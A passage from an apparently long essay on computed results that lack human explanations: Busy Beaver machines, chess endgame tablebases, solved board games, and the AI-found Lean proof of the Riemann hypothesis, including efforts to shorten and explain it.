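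Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that tells mathematicians whether any statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong but still valuable, because every correct proof since has used its method of swapping colours.

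This is strong evidence that proofs do more than certify results, but it doesn't show that a proof nobody understands fails to certify one. Avigad agrees that mathematicians want more from proofs than justification, so much of the disagreement is about which achievement should be called a "proof". De Toffoli and Duede's definition also has trouble with the four-colour theorem, since nobody can follow all the cases in its proof. They could reply that the proof's main ideas are intelligible and the computer only does the routine checking. Nobody can yet say the same of the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which treats the result as established and its explanation as still missing.

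## Busy Beaver numbers: what tiny programs hide

Famous theorems are a biased sample of results. One way to avoid this bias is to take every program of a given size, find out what each one does, and look for a reason. Researchers have done this for very small Turing machines because of a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó set in 1962.

Radó's machines have n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a blank tape, which is all 0s. Some halt and others run forever. BB(n), the nth Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps any halting n-state machine takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

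This two-state machine is a champion:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

Starting in state A, it runs as follows, with the head's new position in bold:

| Step | State | Reads | Tape afterwards |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 **0** |
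| 2 | B | 0 | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 1 **1** 1 |

The run shows only that BB(2) is at least 6. To prove that it is exactly 6, someone has to show that every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or never halts.

### Faster than any computable function

If we knew BB(n), we could find out whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm computes BB(n) for every n.

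BB(n) also eventually overtakes every function that a program can compute. For any such function f, a machine can write the number n on its tape, compute f(n), and then count to f(n) before halting, which takes more than f(n) steps. Computing and counting need a fixed number of states, say 500, and writing n needs a few more for each binary digit. For n = 1,000,000, that might make 540 states in all. This is far fewer than n, so BB(n) must be larger than f(n). The same argument works for every large enough n.

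### A census of five-state machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody beat it in the next 30 years, and in 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. In 2022 Tristan Stérin started bbchallenge, an online collaboration to prove this. Most of its members had no academic post. In 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof for human readers.

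A five-state machine has a table of ten entries. Each entry is either empty, which makes the machine halt, or holds one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, about 16.7 trillion. Most of these differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing entry, and then branches into every way of filling that entry. It also counts machines that differ only in the names of their states once. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, and the proof settles each of them:

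| How the proof settles the machine | Machines |
|---|---:|
| It halts | 48,379,894 |
| It repeats itself forever, in place or shifted along the tape | 126,994,099 |
| Only certain short blocks of symbols ever appear near the head | 6,005,142 |
| The tape always consists of certain repeated words | 6,577 |
| A finite automaton, in some cases with a counter, describes every tape it can reach | 40 |
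| It behaves like another machine already settled | 24 |
| It has a proof of its own | 13 |

Nearly all of the methods for machines that don't repeat themselves work by finding a set of situations that includes the blank tape, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts.

A simple example is a machine with three states, A, B and C. In state A, it moves right over 1s until it meets a 0, writes a 1 and steps left into state B. In state B, it moves left over 1s until it meets a 0, writes a 1 and steps right into state C. In state C, it halts if it reads a 0 and otherwise moves right and returns to state A. The machine never repeats itself, because its row of 1s keeps growing. But it enters state C only by stepping right from the new left end of the row, onto a cell that already holds a 1. So it never reads a 0 in state C, and never halts.

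That is a good explanation, and one sentence of it covers infinitely many steps. The automata in the table are less satisfying. For 23 of the machines, the automaton came either from another program or from a nearly brute-force search that in some cases took weeks. A reader can easily check that such an automaton works and still have no idea what the machine is doing, so people understand fewer machines than general methods settle.

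The percentages also make the results look more impressive than they are. Looping and halting account for almost 97 per cent of the census mainly because most tiny programs do nothing interesting.

### The thirteen sporadic machines

Blanchard and colleagues call the 13 machines with individual proofs "sporadic". One of them counts in a number system whose places are worth Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) instead of powers of two. Another, Skelet #17, runs a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in binary that changes one digit at a time. Its table has ten entries, but the Coq proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long. Nobody has shown that a much shorter proof is impossible.

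Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a loop. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take more than 10²⁶ years to reach the loop, so the proof uses rules that jump over huge numbers of steps. Like 127 million other machines, Skelet #1 runs forever because it repeats itself. But the only known explanation for why the loop begins where it does is the accelerated calculation.

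These proofs were also hard to transfer to another system. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly log of the field, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean in July 2026. Skelet #17 and Skelet #1 were the last two machines finished.

The general methods settle all 858,909 four-state machines, leaving no sporadic cases that need individual proofs. Five-state machines have 13 such cases, or about one in 14 million. For six states, Blanchard and colleagues counted about 33 billion machines, of which about 2,000 had individual proofs and 1,214 were still unsolved. Together these exceptions make up about one machine in 10 million, so their share hardly changed from five states to six, but their number rose to more than 3,000.

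### Six states

Nobody knows BB(6), but mxdys found a lower bound in June 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives it as

$$BB(6) > 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 8.10$$

where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). To get a sense of this number, start with a tower of eight tens and call its value N. Then build a tower of N tens, call its value M, and build a tower of M tens. BB(6) is larger than that. Nobody could have watched the champion halt. We know that it does only because people found rules that summarize enormous stretches of its run, so a very long computation can still have a shortcut.

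Another six-state machine, Antihydra, has resisted every attempt to find out whether it halts. mxdys reported its strange behaviour in June 2024, and a contributor called Racheline soon worked out what it does. In the version given by BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, the machine amounts to this:

1. Start with h = 8 and a counter c = 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1.
3. Halt if c is −1. Otherwise, add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and go back to step 2.

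The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and those of c begin 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the odd values of h so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

This resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can answer every question of a more general type that includes this one. His theorem doesn't show that any particular question is unanswerable.

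Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. Suppose that h is as likely to be odd as even at each step, and let P(n) be the chance that c ever falls to −1 from n. Then

$$P(n) = \tfrac12 P(n-1) + \tfrac12 P(n+2)$$

Substituting P(n) = xⁿ⁺¹ gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. After 2³⁸ rounds of these rules, c had passed 2³⁷. The chance of falling from there to −1 is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

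But h isn't random, and nobody has proved that its odd and even values are spread evenly enough for the argument to hold. Blanchard and colleagues mention that bad models of this kind have assigned a 100 per cent chance of halting to machines that provably never halt. BusyBeaverWiki still listed the question as unsolved in late October 2026.

Statistical arguments don't always strongly favour one outcome. Another six-state machine has an estimated 3/5 chance of ending in a loop and a 2/5 chance of halting. If the estimate is sound, whether the machine halts may depend on the details of its run, much as the millionth digit of π depends on the calculation.

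### Knowing how a machine works without knowing whether it stops

Busy Beaver researchers call a machine a "Cryptid" if, like Antihydra, its behaviour follows a simple rule that leads to a hard unsolved problem. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that looks for such rules. The system runs a machine and compresses its tape into repeated blocks. A Gemini model then generates candidate rules for how the blocks change. The system tests these rules, writes an ordinary proof and translates it into Lean.

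The system found and proved exact rules for 11 six-state machines that had no published analysis. Each machine halts if and only if a short piece of arithmetic reaches a certain result. The system did not determine whether any of the 11 halts, so, as with Antihydra, their rules are known but the halting question is still open. It also produced proofs or faster rules for 15 machines that people had already studied.

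These rules partly explain the machine's behavior by compressing millions of steps into one line, but they don't tell us whether it halts. Skelet #1 is the reverse case. We know that it never halts, but BusyBeaverWiki records the view of Shawn Ligocki, a leading contributor, that it isn't a Cryptid, because nobody has a simple restatement of the conditions under which it would halt. We can therefore have a short description of a process or a reason for its outcome without having the other.

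AI has settled many other six-state machines. The list of unsolved ones, counting equivalent machines once, fell from 1,064 at the start of August 2026 to 608 on 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki credits AI solvers with a large part of September's progress. Solvers settled many of the machines in groups, including 31 counters that work similarly, so a machine that looks isolated may belong to a family that nobody has recognized yet.

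The leftovers are the machines that current methods can't handle, and people have often misjudged what future methods would do. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady solved it in 1983, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues now make the same prediction about BB(6), with some irony. They have a better reason than their predecessors, because proving the value of BB(6) requires settling whether Antihydra halts.

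### Machines that encode famous problems

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can search for a counterexample, like the program for Fermat's Last Theorem, and halt only if it finds one. Some machines of this kind are surprisingly small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists the records:

| The machine halts only if this is false | Earlier record | By October 2026 |
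|---|---:|---:|
| Riemann hypothesis | 744 states (2016) | 95 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | under 400 (1965) | 90 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 25 (2016) | 21 |
| The Collatz rule has only one cycle | 124 (2021) | 14 |
| Every power of 2 above 2⁸ has a 2 among its base-3 digits | 15 (2021) | 14 |

Google DeepMind built the current machines for Goldbach and Riemann. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson jointly built the 744-state machine in *Three announcements*.

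Anyone who knew BB(21) could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture by running the 21-state machine for that many steps. In practice this is hopeless, because even BB(6) is too many steps to run. The table is more useful for showing how few states a machine needs to encode a hard question. Mathematicians took centuries to collect problems like these, but the search through six-state machines turned up Antihydra, a problem about odd and even numbers, when no one was looking for one.

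Two of the machines in the table were open cases until proofs showed that they never halt. James Randels described a machine for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1965, when nobody knew whether it would halt, and Andrew Wiles's proof settled the question. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has now settled it for the 744-state machine and its smaller successors. A census in October 2026 would have counted the 95-state machine as unexplained, but a proof that it never halts appeared a month later.

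### Machines that ZFC can't settle

The standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, can't determine whether certain machines halt. One such machine lists every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is free of contradictions, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC then can't prove that it is free of contradictions, so it can't prove that the machine never halts. If the machine has n states, ZFC can't prove the value of BB(n) either, because with that value it could prove that the machine never halts by checking that it is still running after BB(n) steps.

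In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson used a related statement about graphs to build the first explicit machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts. It had 7,910 states. O'Rear reduced this to 748 in the same month, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists later records of 643 states in 2024, 549 in July 2025 and 432 that August.

On 5 September 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that AI companies should spend heavily on reducing the record, which the post still gave as 549. A user called Mira reached 254 and Elliot Glazer reached 230, both with ChatGPT's help. Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215 on 21 October, with a machine-checked proof he produced using Claude. His machine's full table fits in a little over 500 bytes.

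The first Busy Beaver value that ZFC can't prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). The upper bound has fallen because people have found shorter ways to write a program that searches for contradictions, and the true threshold could be much lower. The only lower bound comes from the BB(5) proof, whose methods ZFC can reproduce. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC can't prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic can't prove the value of BB(10). After the 2025 bound on BB(6), he said in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his guess.

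In November 2026 a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find an even smaller machine, with 192 states, for a different theory. According to the report, which theHigherGeometer quotes, the machine halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. For decades nobody knew whether New Foundations was free of contradictions, but Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have proved that it is, and the Lean community's *New Foundations is consistent* documents a formal version of the proof. The 192-state machine therefore never halts. New Foundations can't prove this but ZFC can, so the machine doesn't lower the record for ZFC.

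The 215-state machine also runs forever for a reason, which is that ZFC has no contradictions. A stronger theory, such as one that adds axioms about very large infinite sets, can prove this. But that theory can't prove whether a similar machine built for it runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for one such theory.

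## Endgame tablebases: perfect chess moves without reasons

Chess endgames provide another complete set of facts, and players had found reasons for many of them long before computers could check. An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play by both sides from every legal position with a given set of pieces. Most tables also give a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. Anyone with a table can play perfectly by looking up the position after each possible move and choosing the best. But the table holds only results and distances, so any reasons have to come from people or programs that study it.

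### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts at the end of the game. Suppose White has a king and a rook, and Black has only a king. Letters stand for the columns of the board and numbers for the rows.

1. Mark every checkmate. In one of them, Black's king is on h8, White's king is on h6 and the rook is on f8.
2. Find every position in which White can reach a checkmate in one move. With the rook on f1 instead, White plays it to f8.
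3. Find every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to one of those. With Black's king on g8, White's king on h6 and the rook on f1, Black can only move to h8, and White then mates.
4. Go back another move. If the rook is on a1 and it is White's turn, White plays it to f1 and mates a move later.
5. Continue until no new positions turn up. All the remaining positions are draws.

White needs only one good move at each turn, while a position counts as lost for Black only if every move loses.

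Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, ran this procedure and found 175,168 positions with White to move and 223,944 with Black to move. The longest win takes 16 moves. Black, when on move, can draw exactly when stalemated or able to capture the undefended rook, which is the case in 22,244 positions. White wins all the others. No similarly short rule is known for the number of moves each win takes.

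Larger tables depend on smaller ones, because a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces. Endings without pawns must also be computed before endings with pawns, because a pawn that crosses the board turns into another piece.

### Seven pieces, and part of eight

According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the free chess site Lichess, there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo generated the tables in five months with software by Ronald de Man. They take up 18.4 terabytes, which works out as

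$$\frac{18.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{423{,}836{,}835{,}667{,}331} \approx 0.35 \text{ bits per position}$$

A yes-or-no question carries this much information when one of the answers is right about 93.5 per cent of the time. The tables therefore contain a great deal of pattern by the standard of minimum description length, but at 18.4 terabytes they are still far too long for anyone to read.

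In the longest seven-piece win, Black can delay White's winning capture until each player has made 517 moves. Tournament rules would let Black claim a draw after 50 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move.

The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through a six-piece win of more than 240 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes some correct endgame play as "artificial" and counter-intuitive. Such moves are hard to understand partly because players usually explain a move by how it improves their position. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) calls the tables "god chess" because "better" and "worse" mean nothing when every position is won, drawn or lost.

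About 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions have eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as have seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set released in 2026 with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column, except those where one side has only a king and that pawn. These tables fill 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and contain 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, and a full set is "not on the horizon".

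The partial set includes a famous position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. On move 66, Black could draw only by moving the bishop to the corner square h1. It took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The table gives the same answer at once, without the analysis.

### What people learned from the tables

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up for a king and knight against a king and two bishops. Players generally believed that it secured a draw until 1983, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the tablebase for this ending and showed that the bishops usually win. The win can take up to 66 moves, so the 50-move rule may still allow a draw. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, studied the ending with the tablebase and then played against it to test what he had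 learned.

Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, had taken a similar test in the late 1970s with a queen against a rook, an ending that takes at most 31 moves to win with perfect play. In his first attempt, he couldn't beat the table's defence within 50 moves. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move, though perfect play would have taken far fewer moves.

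The computer scientist Donald Michie was interested in what form machine knowledge must take for people to use it. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1982) discusses a "human window" between two extremes. A program can store the answer to every position and calculate nothing, or store almost nothing and search through an enormous number of moves. People can't memorize the table or carry out the search, so they need a moderate number of rules and a little calculation. For king and rook against king, beginners learn to confine the lone king to a shrinking box and to look a move or two ahead. This works, though it doesn't always give the fastest mate.

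Several researchers tried to move knowledge from the tables into this window. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) divided endings such as queen against rook into stages with different goals and had a program learn to judge positions in each stage. They wanted play that achieved its goals as reliably as a human expert's, even if it wasn't the fastest.

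Ivan Bratko, Matej Guid, Martin Možina and colleagues later worked on checkmate with a bishop and a knight. This checkmate takes at most 33 moves, but even some grandmasters have failed to deliver it. Their program proposed rules based on the table. When a rule got a position wrong, a chess expert explained what was missing from it, and the program searched for a better rule that used the explanation. This process produced a series of intermediate goals for a student to follow. Chess teachers, including a grandmaster, read the instructions and considered them suitable for teaching.

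This is good evidence that people and programs together can recover reasons from a table. But players had long known how to deliver this mate, so the expert knew roughly what to look for. The long wins with six and seven pieces would be a much harder test, because nobody has a method for them.

Language models have made automatic explanations easier to produce, but many are poor. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight models why the chess engine Stockfish preferred one move to another. The models had to express each reason as a test that a position either passes or fails, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A good reason should separate favourable from unfavourable positions that the model hasn't seen, including some that look very similar. The models' average score was 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1.

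Press and Golubev then had the models build up a stock of general ideas by testing candidate ideas on 200,000 positions. Choosing reasons from this stock raised the average score to 0.235, and fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Picking the best reason for each position from all eight models would have scored 0.660, so the models had often produced a useful idea but did not select it where it applied. Even a perfect score would show only that the reasons track the engine's verdicts, not that they describe how the engine reached them.

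### Compressing the tables

Because the exact answers are known, researchers can measure how small a table becomes when they allow no errors. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues did this for all 145 endings with three to five pieces, storing only the results, not the distances.

| Method | Size in mebibytes |
|---|---:|
| No compression | 113,121 |
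| Decision graphs | 1,377 |
| Decision diagrams | 786 |
| Logic minimization | 637 |
| Syzygy, the standard format | 378 |

The top figure exaggerates the savings, because over 90 per cent of the uncompressed entries are for impossible positions or for reflections or rotations of other positions. Syzygy's files are the smallest partly because they leave out results that a short search through captures can restore. Looking up a position in them therefore takes about 12 times as long as with decision graphs.

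A decision graph is a decision tree with identical branches merged. Each question in these graphs is about one binary digit of the input, such as whether the rook is in an odd or even column, and seldom means anything to a chess player. Even the Syzygy files average 2.6 mebibytes per ending, nearly as large as the text of *War and Peace*.

A decision tree built from questions about chess ideas can still be hard to understand, even though the questions themselves are easier to read. Around 1980, Ross Quinlan built such trees for parts of the rook against knight ending. The trees were always right, but chess experts couldn't make sense of them. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) similarly built trees from features of a Chinese board game, and they took up less space than the full tables for up to four pieces.

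All these sizes are upper bounds, so better concepts might reduce them a great deal. The counting argument rules out compressing arbitrary sets of positions, but *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) suggests that interesting sets may be compressible, such as all positions in which the first player can win within 20 half-moves. The finite automata it used to store positions grew more slowly than the number of positions.

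### Nearly always right

Rules can be much shorter if they don't have to be right every time. Fayed (2021), in *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem*, trained a neural network that classified 85 per cent of endgame positions correctly and a decision tree that classified 79 per cent correctly. That may be enough for a rough judgement, but the chance of a mistake grows over a long win. Suppose a rule picks the right move 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake throws the win away. Following it would complete about 60 per cent of 50-move wins, but only one in 180 wins that take 517 moves.

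In practice many mistakes only waste time, but a good opponent can steer the game towards positions where the rule fails. Garrido Merchán's networks show how bad this can be. A language model wrote every number in them from the rules of the game, without training. The network for king and rook against king never made an illegal move, and it found 84.9 per cent of the available mates in one. But only 7 per cent of its moves brought mate closer, and against the toughest defence it won 0.57 per cent of 3,000 games. In most of the other games it lost the rook for nothing.

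A similar network for king and queen against king found every mate in one and never gave away the queen, yet it won only 9.13 per cent of its games. The only networks of this type that played both endings perfectly had a separate entry for every position, so they were the tables in another form.

King and rook against king has a short method, the box method taught to beginners, although these results alone might suggest otherwise. The networks had to choose each move without looking ahead, while the box method allows a little calculation, so a short set of rules is enough. Failure to find one kind of rule is therefore little evidence about whether another kind exists.

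Much stronger programs make mistakes too. Haque (2021) compared the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, with the tablebases for three to five pieces and found that it still made errors in some types of position.

Exceptions also greatly increase the computation needed to build the tables. A pawn that reaches the far side nearly always becomes a queen, but occasionally another piece is the only good choice. Solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires first solving 175 eight-piece endings. Lichess notes that assuming every pawn becomes a queen would cut this to eight, but would make some answers wrong.

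### Checkers and Othello

Checkers and Othello show that the result of a complete game may explain little. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three ways to solve a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result from the starting position, a weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it, and a strong solution covers every position that could arise. Chess endgame tables are strong solutions for the positions they contain.

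Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. They combined a search from the opening with a database of all positions with ten or fewer pieces. By Garrido Merchán's figures, the database stores 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, or about a twentieth of a bit per position.

Othello is also a draw with perfect play, and Takizawa showed this without examining all of the game's roughly 10²⁸ positions. A proof that a player can avoid losing must cover every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each. Takizawa's program predicted which replies would work and listed the positions with 36 empty squares that had to be solved to confirm them. A modified version of the Othello program Edax then solved those positions. When a prediction was wrong, Takizawa's program added the correct value and made a new list, until there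 was nothing left to check. The finished player looks up its early moves in these results and uses Edax to calculate the rest.

Human experts had already predicted that Othello was a draw. The computation proved them right, but didn't supply a shorter reason.

Even if some of these results have no short explanation, the same may not be true of science or mathematics. People invented the rules of chess, and a table includes every legal arrangement of the pieces, however absurd. Physical laws apply across an enormous range of cases, and mathematicians often choose definitions because they lead to general theorems. A complete table can also give a misleading picture of the positions people care about, because those that players reach are far from typical. The partial eight-piece tables cover 1.3 per cent of the legal positions but about half of the eight-piece endings in real games, because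 they include positions with opposing pawns, which are on the board from the first move and often survive until the end.

### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players conventionally avoided this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. According to Press and Golubev, AlphaGo's developers estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

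After AlphaGo won the game, experts explained that the stone had given it influence over the centre of the board. This is a sensible reason in ordinary Go terms, but they found it only after seeing how the game went. Full-sized Go is unsolved, so there is no table we could use to check whether the move was the best one, or whether central influence was what made it strong.

An idea that recurs in many games is easier to test than move 37, for which players have one game and a plausible explanation. In chess, AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, often advanced the pawn at the edge of the board towards a castled king. Masters who studied its games saw that the pawn restricted the king's movements, and other players can now try the same plan. DeepMind has since tried to teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's less familiar ideas.

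## How far the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been shortened and explained

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the AI proof of November 2026 may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Nobody can check whether move 37 was the best move, but machines can check a formal proof, so mathematicians know that this one is correct, although they are still trying to understand why it works.

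The hypothesis concerns the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

At s = 2, for example, the terms add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains how this sum relates to primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same total. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average distribution, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes stray about as little as they could.

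### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude as 175,187 Lean files, without a paper. The proof also covered a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

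Checking a major proof usually takes months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified this one the next day, using four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
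3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Checking the proof required people to read very little. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the size of the exported proof as 61.6 gigabytes. The fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it, using 64 threads.

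A rival proof, 940 pages written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, appeared on the same day. Mathematicians could read it, but unlike the unreadable AI proof, it did not hold up. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

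Many early reports said that Alpöge's proof would fill 250,000 pages, a figure from his announcement that he called a joke three days later. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end".

### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began shortening the proof immediately. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite by Claude, in a readable edition and a compact one. Most of the totals below come from Dehaye (2026), *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. The compact edition's total and the counts of code without comments and blank lines come from Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

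| Date (2026) | Version | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20 November | Original | 17,507,967 | about 15 million |
| 20–26 November | Original, trimmed by volunteers | 13,737,791 | |
| 25 November | Rewriting, readable edition | 477,927 | about 300,000 |
| 25 November | Rewriting, compact edition | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |
| 27 November | Readable edition after further edits | 480,238 | |

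The proof shrank in five days by a factor of about 155 if we count every line, or nearly 200 if we count only code. Headlines give a larger figure, a cut of more than 99.5 per cent or a factor of about 230, because they compare all the lines of the original with only the code of the compact edition. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition the following day and that its five main statements are identical to the original ones.

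Deleting unused code had shortened the proof much less. One early project found that it could remove only about 8 per cent, and its trimmed version never compiled. By Jay's account, the final argument made up 6.6 per cent of the original proof, and the rest built the tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain.

Sernau has revealed only part of the method. He replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which produced one long, flat proof, then looked for steps to simplify and condensed the result with definitions again. In the original, related steps could be in different files, each behind its own layer of definitions, so anyone working file by file would miss the repetition. Lemmas and definitions usually make proofs shorter, as in Boolos's inference, but a poor choice can hide repetition.

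Some parts needed different mathematics. Sernau's example is the material on Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about the number systems that arise from dividing a circle into equal parts. The new proof avoids this material entirely, so the rewriting shortened the argument as well as the code.

After 25 November progress almost stopped. Volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes in two days, but the readable edition grew slightly, and the number of definitions and lemmas that the theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck in a "local minimum", where small changes no longer help and someone needs a bigger idea, though two days is a short time to judge by. A separate version suggests that the proof can be cut below 76,000 lines. A user called jychang was writing it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol when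 the rewriting appeared, and reported being about 70 per cent finished after 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, though the remaining part may have been the hardest.

Jay estimates that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because the compact edition packs more mathematics into each line.

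### How the argument goes

The proof turns a question about zeros into a question about how large a certain sum over primes can get. The sum is

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The first part counts primes and their powers up to y, giving more weight to small ones, and the other terms subtract the expected total. The remainder is a sum of waves, one for each zero, plus a constant and some tiny terms. A zero with real part ½ produces a wave that grows like √y, while a zero with real part 0.6 would produce one that grows like y^0.6, which is ten billion times as large as √y at y = 10^100.

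*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated atlas that McBurnett credits to Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Combine G with similar sums, using positive weights so that the wave from a zero can't cancel out.
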